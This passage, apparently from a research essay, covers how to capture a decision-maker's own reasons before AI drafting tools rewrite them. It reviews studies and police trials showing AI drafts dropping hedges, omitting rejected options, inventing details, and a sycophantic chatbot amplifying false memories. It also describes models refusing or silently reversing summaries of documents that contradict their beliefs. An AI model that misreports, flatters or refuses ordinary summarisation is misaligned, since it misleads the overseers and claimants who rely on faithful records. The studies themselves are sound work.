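For most decisions, a spoken note is probably the most useful record for the effort it takes. Ericsson and Simon mention a finding that people evaluate and censor their ideas more when they write them down than when they say them. If the caseworker had typed her reasons, she might well have left out the one-month suspension she rejected. Even a spoken note will be incomplete, so a supervisor shouldn't conclude that she never thought of something because she didn't mention it.

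Thinking aloud would show whether the caseworker made up her mind about the hospital stay before she looked at the payments. According to Ericsson and Simon, people's thinking changes little when they voice thoughts already in mind, but it can change when they have to select or explain those thoughts. She should therefore be told to say whatever comes to mind, without justifying each step. People tend to stop talking under a heavy mental load, and they report routine steps less fully because those steps have become automatic with practice. An experienced caseworker may therefore say least about the hardest and easiest cases. Because thinking aloud takes extra effort, it makes more sense for a sample of decisions than for all of them.

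A form can prompt for things people leave out of a hurried note, such as the options they rejected. But a compulsory box can push people who have no answer to give one anyway, much as a police checklist may have produced the sentence about an unobstructed view. A list of reasons to tick is worse. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people who don't know their reasons pick a plausible one, and the list gives them plausible reasons to choose from. A form with three or four open questions that accepts "nothing" and "I don't know" as answers partly avoids these problems.

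An interviewer can ask what "probably" meant. As with child witnesses, details that a person volunteers are better evidence than agreement with the interviewer's suggestions. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone solving a problem in stages. If asked whether they used stages, the person could say yes without remembering anything, so that answer proves little. If they describe particular stages that fit the rest of the evidence, the description more likely came from memory. If the caseworker brings up a month's suspension and the rent herself, she very likely thought about both.

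### Reasons inferred from logs

Logs are appealing because they require no extra work from the decision-maker. Suppose the benefits system logs that the caseworker opened the recommendation at 10:02, opened the record of phone calls at 10:03 and clicked "reject" at 10:04. A language model could infer that a call about the hospital stay changed her mind, and in this case it would be right.

Wang's warning about plausible rationales still applies when the guess is right, and predicting decisions correctly doesn't establish the reasons for them either. A model may predict how people gamble by assuming they particularly dislike losses, but general caution could produce many of the same choices. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change something that would affect choices under only one of them, such as what counts as a loss. Wang also expects a researcher to specify what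 the explanation is about and to limit the claim to the setting tested.

One test Wang suggests is to swap the outcome. Given the same log with "approve" as the last click, the model might write that the caseworker had checked the phone record and found no good excuse for the missed appointment. If that explanation is as convincing as the one for rejecting, the log is weak evidence of her reason. Wang says purely observational data will often support no more than a hypothesis, and an office's logs are observational. Nobody can rerun the morning without the phone call to see whether she would still have rejected the recommendation.

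The caseworker knows things that no log contains, such as her own worry about the rent and how the daughter sounded on the phone. A supervisor can question her about them, whereas questioning the model would only produce more inference. Her explanation may still be unreliable about influences she never noticed. If outsiders' guesses matched what participants reported, a model's guess about those influences might be as good as hers.

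Logs are better used to check a decision-maker's account of her reasons than to infer those reasons. They can show that she never opened the loan agreement, or that she had the file on screen for two seconds. If an office does infer reasons, it should label them as inferred and not show them to her until she has given her own.

### Why the account has to come first

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, argues for this order in police work. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, gives a further reason for officers to describe an incident before they see any video of it: memory is easy to alter, so the footage may overwrite details they would otherwise have recalled. A report that AI drafts from the footage carries the same risk. Such a report also provides less evidence than an officer's own account, because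 the officer's memory is a separate source from the video and a summary of the video is not.

A draft can also give people a justification they did not have when they acted. Stanley gives the example of an officer who makes an illegal search, then reads a draft based on background audio that the officer never heard but that happens to justify the search. Similarly, a caseworker who overruled a system on a hunch could find a respectable reason in her draft. Stanley adds that having to write down their reasons reminds officers of the limits on their power, and that a ready-made draft removes this reminder. These are an advocacy group's arguments, not experimental findings.

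*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested whether people remember which ideas were theirs. In it, 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each. They did some of the thinking and writing alone and some with a chatbot. About a week later, they had to say where each idea had come from.

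| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | Participant with AI | 64% |
| Participant with AI | Participant | 38% |
| Participant with AI | Participant with AI | 79% |

Guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time, so a score of 38% means that people usually claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own once they had put them into their own words. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If the same holds for reasons, a caseworker who carefully rewrites an AI draft may be more likely to mistake its reasons for their own than one who leaves the wording alone. The error rates could be much lower in an office, because remembering why you overruled a system this morning is easier than remembering forty quick ideas.

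False information can also change what people remember about events. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* describes two experiments in which Kevin Cochran and colleagues showed people secretly altered versions of their own answers about a filmed or photographed crime. In the second experiment, 54% of those who hadn't guessed the purpose later changed their choice from a photo line-up to match the alteration. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots increased false memories by slipping false details into conversations with 180 people. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the study tested immediate recall of an article with no particular personal relevance to its readers. None of these experiments tested people's memory of their own reasons, but recording an account before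 showing a draft takes so little effort that an office needn't wait for an experiment that does.

### Leading questions in an AI-run interview

An office might have a chatbot, rather than a colleague, interview the caseworker, which costs less and can happen straight away. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of misleading questions in such an interview. Two hundred people watched a silent video of a shop robbery, and some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

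A control group that answered no misleading questions had false memories on an average of 11% of the five points. The rate was 22% for people who answered the questions in an online survey, 27% for those who got them from a chatbot with a fixed script, and 36% when a language model also responded to each answer. When someone agreed about the camera, the model confirmed it, explained how important the footage could be and praised their attention to detail. A week later, the rate in the language model group was about the same, at 37%.

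The researchers had instructed the model to agree with people and had planted the false details, so 36% isn't an estimate for an ordinary interview. But the comparison shows that the misleading questions did harm even in a plain survey, and that the model's replies made it worse.

An AI interviewer could ask misleading questions without anyone intending it. If it has access to the claimant's file, it may ask, "How did the loan agreement affect your decision?", which presupposes that the caseworker read the agreement. If it has only her first answer, it may still overstate her certainty by turning "they probably are" into "So you were satisfied that it was a loan?" A sycophantic chatbot might then call that a sound reason.

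Pressing someone for an answer is also risky. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could predict from patterns when he would win a game but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters insisted, he gave a wrong description. An AI interviewer should therefore accept "I don't know" and move on. It should have no access to the file, ask fixed open questions and make no comment on the answers. To follow up, it can repeat the caseworker's exact words and ask her to say more.

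### How courts treat reasons supplied later

Courts also distrust reasons given after a decision. In the leading American case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had relied on principles from earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court held that those principles did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would not uphold the order on those. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. An agency can therefore reach the same outcome for a better reason, but only by making a new decision.

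English courts allow a little more. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council refused to house a family who had left Greece. Its letter said it wasn't satisfied that they had suffered harassment there. When the family went to court, the housing officer gave a different reason. The Court of Appeal set the refusal aside. It held that later evidence may clarify the stated reasons, and in exceptional cases correct or add to them, but should not fundamentally alter them. Its examples of errors that could be corrected included a transcription error and words left out by accident.

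That exception could matter for AI drafts. If a draft turned "probably" into a certainty, a recording from the day of the decision would be good evidence that the software had misreported the caseworker, not that she had changed her story. Without a recording, her correction would look much like the housing officer's. And if the office had an AI system reconstruct her reasons from logs after the claimant sued, signing them would not make them reasons she had given at the time. Even a recording might not help the office, because a court may still hold the office to its official letter, and the recording could show that the letter was wrong.

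### A short capture procedure

For a decision like the caseworker's, the whole procedure need take only a minute or two:

1. She makes the decision. The software shows her no draft, summary or suggested reason.
2. Within a few minutes, she answers four questions aloud. What did you decide, and what mattered most? What did you rely on, and how did you learn of it? What else did you consider? What are you unsure about?
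3. She may answer "nothing" or "I don't know". Neither a colleague nor the software proposes an answer.
4. The software saves the recording, the questions and the time, and only then writes a draft.
5. If the draft or the file reminds her of something else, she adds it as a dated addition and leaves the original account unchanged.

For serious or disputed decisions, a person can interview her the same day, after she has recorded her own account.

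For some offices, this will still be too much. The minimum worth having is one timestamped sentence in the decision-maker's own words, recorded before any draft appears, that gives the main reason and the biggest doubt. The caseworker's might have been, "He was in hospital, his daughter rang; haven't seen proof of the loan." That wouldn't have recorded that she considered a suspension, but it would have exposed the invented documents and shown which reason came first. If a decision-maker leaves no account, the record should show that they gave no reasons at the time, and the software should not supply any.

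## How AI drafting changes what a person said

After the software saves the caseworker's recording, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and the software works out who said what. To draft the record, a language model then chooses what to keep, rewrites it in the expected form, and fills in anything that form seems to need. The model may do all three tasks in one pass, but they produce different errors, which need different remedies.

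One sentence from the caseworker illustrates them: "He says they're a loan, and they probably are, but I haven't seen anything in writing." The altered versions below are invented.

| Stage | Typical error | What the sentence could become |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A short word goes missing or changes | "…but I have seen anything in writing" |
| Deciding who spoke | One person's words go to another | The supervisor, not the caseworker, hasn't seen anything in writing |
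| Selecting content | A qualification drops out | "He says they're a loan, and they probably are." |
| Rewriting | Doubt and attribution disappear | "The payments are a loan." |
| Filling gaps | A standard detail appears | "The caseworker checked the loan agreement." |

Drafting errors can also build on transcription errors. A person who read "I have seen anything in writing" would realise that the transcript was garbled, but a language model might change it to "she has seen written evidence", and readers of the draft would see no sign of a problem.

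How often the first two stages go wrong depends heavily on the recording. In *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, Srbinovska et al. (2025) ran the speech recogniser Whisper on body-camera footage from Rochester, New York. It did well on routine traffic stops, but in noisy scenes it repeated phrases and missed key details. In recordings longer than about half an hour, the software that separated the voices began to confuse speakers. It usually captured the officers, who wore the microphones, better than the civilians. The researchers also compared 20 transcripts from two versions of Whisper, and on average each version lacked more than a third of the words in the other. This measures how much the versions disagreed, not how many errors either made. A caseworker dictating alone in a quiet room would be much easier to transcribe than this footage, but a panel arguing over a decision might not be.

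Models, like police officers, seem prone to leaving things out when they select content. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations of AI-written summaries of medical records now find omission to be the most common failure. It is also the hardest to spot. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no text to inspect, so a summary can lack a decision or a qualification even though everything in it is supported.

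Models may invent less than people do when summarising. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites earlier studies that found fewer invented statements in AI summaries than in the human-written ones used for comparison, although it disputes the wider view that models have solved summarisation. An AI draft could therefore contain fewer invented statements than a colleague's write-up and still misstate how sure the caseworker was.

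### Doubt becomes certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured what happens to words like "probably" when models rewrite text. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and asked them to paraphrase each sentence or rewrite it for a different reader. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements matched the consensus of human readers more closely than the average reader's did, although the readers agreed with each other only weakly.

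The table gives the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
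| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The radiology sentences are the better comparison for an oversight record, because they state a professional's judgement about one case. The models made uncertain radiology sentences more certain 25–30% of the time. One report offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a scan, and Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the finding to lung disease.

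Larger models didn't reliably solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the paraphrased radiology sentences, barely fewer than the much smaller Haiku. But when models rewrote complete radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2–5% of the sentences. The lower rate may be partly because many sentences in a full report express no doubt, and Belem and colleagues have tested this measure less thoroughly. Still, it suggests that the single-sentence rates overstate how often certainty changes in a whole account.

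After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five paraphrases, 40% did. An office does something similar when it drafts a record, shortens it for the case summary and then condenses the summary for a manager. Writing each version from the original account would be safer.

Belem and colleagues tested telling the model to keep the certainty of the science sentences unchanged, preserve their meaning and invent nothing. The share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the remaining changes raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. An office's records would then be unbiased on average, but a caseworker's "probably" could still disappear from an individual record.

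Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found a related change in 4,900 summaries by ten older models. They looked for summaries that dropped a limit such as "75% of patients", turned a past result into a present-tense rule, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models broadened them least. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those by human experts. In a caseworker's record, the same change could turn "I took his word for it this time" into "The caseworker accepts claimants' statements about loans", which a supervisor would read as a policy.

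In that study, the models generalised more often when told to avoid inaccuracies. Reducing the randomness of the output doesn't clearly help either. Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer broad conclusions when they set it to zero, but Belem and colleagues got more changes in certainty when they did the same.

### Close calls and rejected options

A record that keeps every "probably" can still make a difficult decision look easy if it leaves out what counted against it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing*, where a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They had seven AI systems write research reports with citations. For each main claim, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge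 then scored how far the claim overstated the evidence.

Depending on the set of questions, 25–27% of the claims by GPT-5.6 Sol contained a material or more serious overstatement, compared with 45–54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. These systems are much newer than the ones Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models. But reconciling dozens of documents is harder than summarising a minute of speech, so the comparison holds better when the drafting software also reads the claimant's file and the office's policies and has to weigh sources that may disagree.

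Even a light edit can damage an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, using a human expert's feedback. One student argued that the perks didn't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps", kept the conclusion, and added that the country would have to wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A reader who checked only the conclusion would have approved this version, even though the reason given now supported the opposite conclusion.

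In another essay, the student listed four arguments against the cars before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced the four arguments to a remark that the technology was imperfect. The caseworker's draft lost the one-month suspension in a similar way. Abdulhai and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens. The students' own revisions, made with the same feedback, changed the meaning much less by the paper's measure.

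Models also tend to replace specific details with general terms. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal narratives, they used "I" less and replaced explicit reasoning with compressed, abstract interpretation. For example, a model might change "His daughter rang to tell us" to "mitigating circumstances were identified", which could describe many other cases. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the rise in abstract language by 76% but helped less with some other changes. That instruction is probably worth including when a model drafts a record of someone's reasons.

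### When the source contradicts the model

These studies mostly used texts that were unlikely to contradict what a model would normally say is true, which *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's beliefs. That paper tested what happens when a text does contradict them. It used 940 pairs of documents, written like reports on large studies and averaging 264 words each. The two documents in a pair differed only in whether the central claim agreed with the model's beliefs. In one pair, one document concluded that babies should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Other pairs covered stereotypes, mathematics, basic facts and contested political or moral questions.

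The models had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The *faithfulness gap* is then a simple subtraction:

faithfulness gap = % faithful when the claim agrees with the model − % faithful when it doesn't

Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were faithful 99.0% of the time for documents that matched its beliefs and 66.7% of the time for those that didn't, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, this was the largest gap among 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from partway through training), and the smallest was 3.8 points. Every checkpoint was at least 94% faithful to the documents that matched its beliefs, so the gaps don't reflect a general inability to summarise. An AI judge labelled the summaries, and its verdicts on faithfulness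 matched the majority view of five people on all 100 summaries in a sample.

The models failed in different ways, and the differences matter more to a reader than the totals do, because an office can respond to a refusal or a disclaimer but not to a change of meaning it doesn't know about. On documents containing dangerous health claims, false science or stereotypes, one version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reported the opposite of what the document said 46.9% of the time, with no sign of the change. Claude Sonnet reversed the meaning in only 1.3% of these cases but refused to summarise 46.6% of them. Gemma 3 27B reported the claim and attached a visible disclaimer 24.4% of the time.

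Much of the problem came from the training that makes models helpful and safe. The gap for Tulu 3 70B was 4.2 points after training on example answers, and 31.2 after a further stage that trained it to prefer some answers to others. Zahraei and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without safety examples. Removing the examples made the models more faithful to the unsafe documents but slightly less faithful to those with wrong facts or mathematics, so safety training isn't the only cause. Larger models often had larger gaps too. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

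Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. An instruction to report only what the document stated, without adding any knowledge or opinion, raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to the disagreeing documents from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Claude Sonnet reached only 75.5% with the same instruction. Of the 15 models tested this way, four got worse and one didn't change. Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on stereotypes fell by 26 points. It had often reported an offensive claim and added a disclaimer, which the instruction ruled out. Asking models to reason step by step before summarising widened the gap for several of them, to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

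Retraining worked better, cutting one small model's gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers rewrote the model's training examples to favor faithful summaries of disagreeable documents. A developer could retrain a model this way, but an office that buys drafting software usually can't.

However, on contested moral, political and scientific questions, where the models did not strongly favor one answer, every model was at least 86.6% faithful when simply asked for a summary. The average gap on these subjects was close to zero.

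### Whether this applies to a reviewer's reasons

No model has a settled answer to whether one man's sister lent him money. Most of what the caseworker said is more like the contested questions than like a false claim about vaccines, so the 86.6% figure is probably the better guide to her record. Applying the larger gaps to a reviewer's reasons is an inference, because Zahraei and colleagues tested one-sentence summaries of artificial research reports, not explanations of decisions.

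The inference is most plausible when a reviewer rejects something the model believes. Suppose a doctor overrules a recommendation because she thinks the standard guideline is wrong for very frail patients. A model trained on many texts endorsing the guideline might report her view as a "concern", or write that she made an exception to a sound rule. The risk could be higher still if the same model made the recommendation and then wrote up her reasons for rejecting it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model treats its own recommendation as a belief in this sense.

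AI drafting seems more likely to soften what a person said than to reverse it. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, which are closer to ordinary speech than the artificial reports. When the models were asked only for a summary, they were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts, mostly by weakening the claims, and they almost never reversed the meaning. In a record of an override, the same weakening might turn "the system is wrong about this" into "the caseworker had reservations about the recommendation".

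AI drafting may also hide prejudice. If a caseworker said that she didn't believe a claimant because of his nationality, an auditor would need to see exactly that, and a model that softened the remark would conceal her prejudice. On documents that stated stereotypes, Claude Sonnet's summaries were faithful only 25% of the time and GPT-4o's 59%.

Some evidence suggests the result shouldn't be extended too far. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each scientific finding, and found that agreement didn't predict changes in certainty. Perhaps models' beliefs matter when a source flatly contradicts them, while ordinary hedges are lost through habits of style. But the reassuring figure of 86.6% for contested questions comes from models that summarised without reasoning first. When Claude Sonnet had to reason step by step, its faithfulness on these questions fell to 30.7%,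 often because it treated the document as satire or a thought experiment. An office using a model that reasons before it writes can't assume its summaries will be at least 86.6% faithful on such questions.

### When the vendor's product is the subject

People often explain an override by pointing to a fault in the system. The caseworker did this by saying, "I don't think the system has that," but the draft left the remark out. The tool may have omitted it innocently, because it sounds like an aside. That explanation would be harder to trust if the same company had sold the office both the recommendation system and the drafting tool.

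In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) describes a conflict of interest in policing. Axon sells Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, but it also sells the cameras, licence plate readers, drones and Taser weapons that may appear in those reports. Motorola Solutions, which sells a rival report-writing product, owns the plate-reader company Vigilant. Before Motorola bought it, Vigilant told police in a training slideshow that if they could leave its equipment out of a report, "that is what is recommended". Stanley argues that a company with a drafting tool wouldn't have to persuade officers to do this, because it could adjust the model or its instructions instead.

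He doubts that any company is doing this yet. His evidence shows a motive, an opportunity, and one case of a company trying to influence reports by other means. But customers would struggle to notice if it happened, because they usually can't see the model's training or instructions and, as at Hillsborough, a single record wouldn't reveal the pattern.

An office can reduce the risk by buying the two products from different companies. It could also use the paired design from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* and give the tool invented accounts that differ only in whether they blame the vendor's system or a competitor's. If the tool drops criticism of the vendor more often than criticism of the competitor, the office has grounds to complain even if it hasn't seen the tool's instructions.

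### Choosing how the software drafts

Free prose gives a model the most room to change an account. The main alternative is for the model to choose passages from the transcript and add short headings. For most of the open models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, asking for the conclusion in the document's own wording produced the smallest gaps. But Claude Sonnet's gap grew to 45.4 points, the largest in the study, so asking a model for someone's exact words doesn't guarantee getting them. A simple program can ensure that quotations match the transcript by checking each one and rejecting any that differ. It wouldn't catch an error in the transcript itself, or a quotation that left out a qualification such as "but I haven't seen anything in writing".

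More elaborate prompting may not be worth the effort. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tried eight methods with GPT-4.1, including extracting key sentences first, citing source sentences, planning, and having the model criticise and revise its draft. They compared these with a plain request and with three models that reason internally. Approaches that made summaries more like human-written ones tended to make them less faithful to the source. The plain request did well on both measures, and GPT-5 was the most faithful.

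If an office wants prose, it can require a quotation for every claim. A reader could then see "The payments are a loan" next to "they probably are" and spot the difference. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version for searching police footage. The model may cite a 30-second stretch only after examining it again with the question in mind, and the software deletes citations to anything else. The evaluation tests how well the system sorts footage, not whether its cited answers are right. Citations also can't ensure that a claim is no stronger than its source, since the overstated reports that Singha Roy and colleagues studied were full of citations.

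AI drafting tools need a rule for missing information, because a model that has to produce a complete record will tend to fill in the gaps. OmniEye's instructions require the model to mark anything it can't see or hear as not determinable. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Draft One puts bracketed placeholders in its text for officers. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a paper by Axon staff and academic colleagues, explains that the software won't let an officer continue until they have edited every placeholder. This makes gaps hard to ignore, but like a compulsory box on a form, it can push people to enter something just to move on. "Not stated" should therefore be an acceptable final entry where the record calls for a reason.

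A second model can check the draft, preferably one that comes from a different developer and receives only the account and the draft. It should check whether the account supports each claim in the draft, and then whether the draft leaves out any point in the account. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes useful questions for the first check, such as whether a summary omits hedges or presents something tentative as definite.

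To catch omissions, Lin and Welch trained a checker on clinicians' old summaries to learn which sentences clinicians tended to keep and flag any missing from an AI summary. Each check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. However, a checker trained on caseworkers' old notes might learn to ignore the options caseworkers rejected if they rarely recorded them. Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid this by testing one chosen fact at a time. They change that fact in the source and measure how much the probability a model assigns to the unchanged summary falls, on the theory that a summary that includes the fact should fit the altered source badly. An office with only a minute of speech to cover can more simply have the checker list every point. The office should still treat a clean result with caution, since Yuan and Zhang found that AI judges rated summaries as more faithful than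 people did.

For the caseworker, extracts with marked gaps might produce this:

> The decision-maker rejected the recommendation to stop housing benefit: "Keep paying, and I'll look again in six weeks." The main reason concerned the missed appointment: "He was in hospital that week, his daughter rang to tell us, and I don't think the system has that." The two payments were from the claimant's sister: "He says they're a loan, and they probably are, but I haven't seen anything in writing." The decision-maker considered suspending him for a month until he sends something in, but rejected that too: "He'd fall behind on the rent, so no." The decision-maker did not say when the daughter rang.

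## What trials of AI-drafted records found in policing, medicine and social work

Most of the drafting tools that police forces, hospitals and councils have tried write continuous prose rather than extracts like those above. Police forces have tested theirs most publicly, but mainly for speed. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police footage, points out that evaluators have judged such tools by officers' acceptance and time saved, not by whether the output is faithful to the evidence. The best-designed police trial measured time, and the most careful counts of errors come from medicine.

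### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon's Draft One is the best-studied police tool. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) says that hundreds of American departments use it. An officer uploads body-camera footage and picks the type of incident, such as a traffic violation. The software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a report with gaps. The officer fills the gaps, then edits and approves the report. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative.

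The tools draft only from a recording's audio. They can't interpret the video, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, so officers are advised to describe the situation aloud as it unfolds. An officer's reason for searching a car gets into the draft only if someone says it on the recording.

In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, argues that a report should contain what the officer perceived, so a draft based on a transcript can't be complete. On the same podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, gives the example of someone who sweats and looks around while telling a story that might seem convincing on paper.

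The caseworker's reasons are easier to capture because her recording is her own account. A body camera records an event, and the officer may not give an account of it until the draft is on the screen. Even a perfect summary of the audio could therefore omit the officer's reasons.

To limit some of the risks, Axon calibrated the model to prevent speculation and set it by default to draft reports only for minor incidents, excluding arrests and felonies, according to Police Magazine. An Axon manager said the company had also turned down the model's "creativity dial" to reduce embellishment (Fortune, 2024). Less randomness may help with invented facts, but the studies of certainty and generalisation have conflicting results on whether it keeps a summary from overstating its source.

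*This is herculean* (Baig, 2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police is piloting Draft One in Alberta and British Columbia for everything from traffic tickets to serious offences, except major crimes such as murder.

### Whether it saves time

Adams says that when Axon launched Draft One in 2024, it claimed the tool would save 82% of report-writing time. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, only some of whom had access to the tool. The researchers used time stamps to measure how long officers took to write 755 reports. Officers spent nearly an hour on each report, and the software made no difference to that time.

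About half of the officers who used Draft One nevertheless said it had saved them time. The department decided not to buy it. Adams told RTI International that Draft One alone would have cost about 11% of the money left in the budget after payroll. Anchorage's police also gave it up after a three-month trial, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025).

Other departments report large time savings. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, quotes a police captain in Campbell whose officers said they had saved about 50 hours in the first month. That figure comes from officers' impressions, which were wrong in Manchester. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the police found that reports took eight minutes with the software and 23 without it. This result is harder to dismiss, but officers may have used the software for simpler incidents, which would have taken less time anyway.

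The Manchester trial is also two years old, and language models have improved a great deal since, so a new trial might well find that AI drafting saves time. That wouldn't show that the reports were accurate, because the fastest way to finish a report is to approve the draft without reading it.

### What supervisors thought of the reports

In 2026, Adams and other researchers asked 92 American police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial. The supervisors had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, and the supervisors were no better than chance at identifying them.

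Computer analysis showed that the AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read. The supervisors did not rate the two sets of reports reliably differently in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. In a summary quoted by the ACLU, Adams describes this as a drop from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile.

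Neither the study's abstract nor Adams's summary mentions showing the supervisors any footage, and Adams calls the measure "perceived accuracy". A supervisor who has only the report can notice that it is vague or contradicts itself, but can't tell that a believable sentence is false. The study therefore measured how accurate the reports seemed, not how faithful they were.

The statistical evidence is not very strong either. The researchers tested six aspects of the ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.008. The AI-assisted reports did score lower on all six aspects, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the six were independent. But they may not be independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report may well mark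 it down on everything.

The same objection applies to the best evidence in Axon's favour. For *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, which Axon staff co-wrote, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones officers had written with the software. The assisted reports scored higher on all six measures, but on two of them the difference was only 0.01 points. The differences on two others reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but neither would pass the stricter test. One of those two measures was terminology (4.20 against 3.97, p = 0.033), and a report can use the right terms but get the facts wrong.

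Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, but they approved about 22% of reports whether or not officers had used the software. Their doubts therefore wouldn't have helped an office that relies on supervisors to reject weak records. The ACLU concludes from the ratings that AI writing doesn't fool experienced police managers, but the approval rates suggest otherwise.

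### Errors that sound plausible

Fradella and White describe an Australian test that ABC News reported in October 2026. Police ran Draft One on a past case involving someone with a hidden firearm. The draft included the claim that this person had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

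This contradiction is dangerous because a prosecutor might consider the invented threats when deciding on charges. The speech recogniser may have missed the word "no", or the language model may have added the threats because guns and threats often appear together in police reports. The sentence fits the rest of the story, so a reader without the footage would have little reason to question it. One example can't show how often this happens.

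Other errors are easier to spot. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

Many errors are ordinary and plausible. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a Draft One report, which prosecutors in King County, Washington, cited, that wrongly placed an officer at the scene. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers testing another Axon product, Form One, complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when someone stated them clearly in the footage. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. A reader can't spot a wrong number plate without checking it.

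Mistakes in an AI-generated police report can also distort people's memory and perceptions of an incident, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* In their experiment, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident, then saw the AI-generated report 24 hours later. An officer who checks a draft from memory may therefore be using a memory that the draft has already altered, although an officer who was at the incident might be harder to mislead than participants who had only read about it.

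### AI-written witness statements in Hertfordshire

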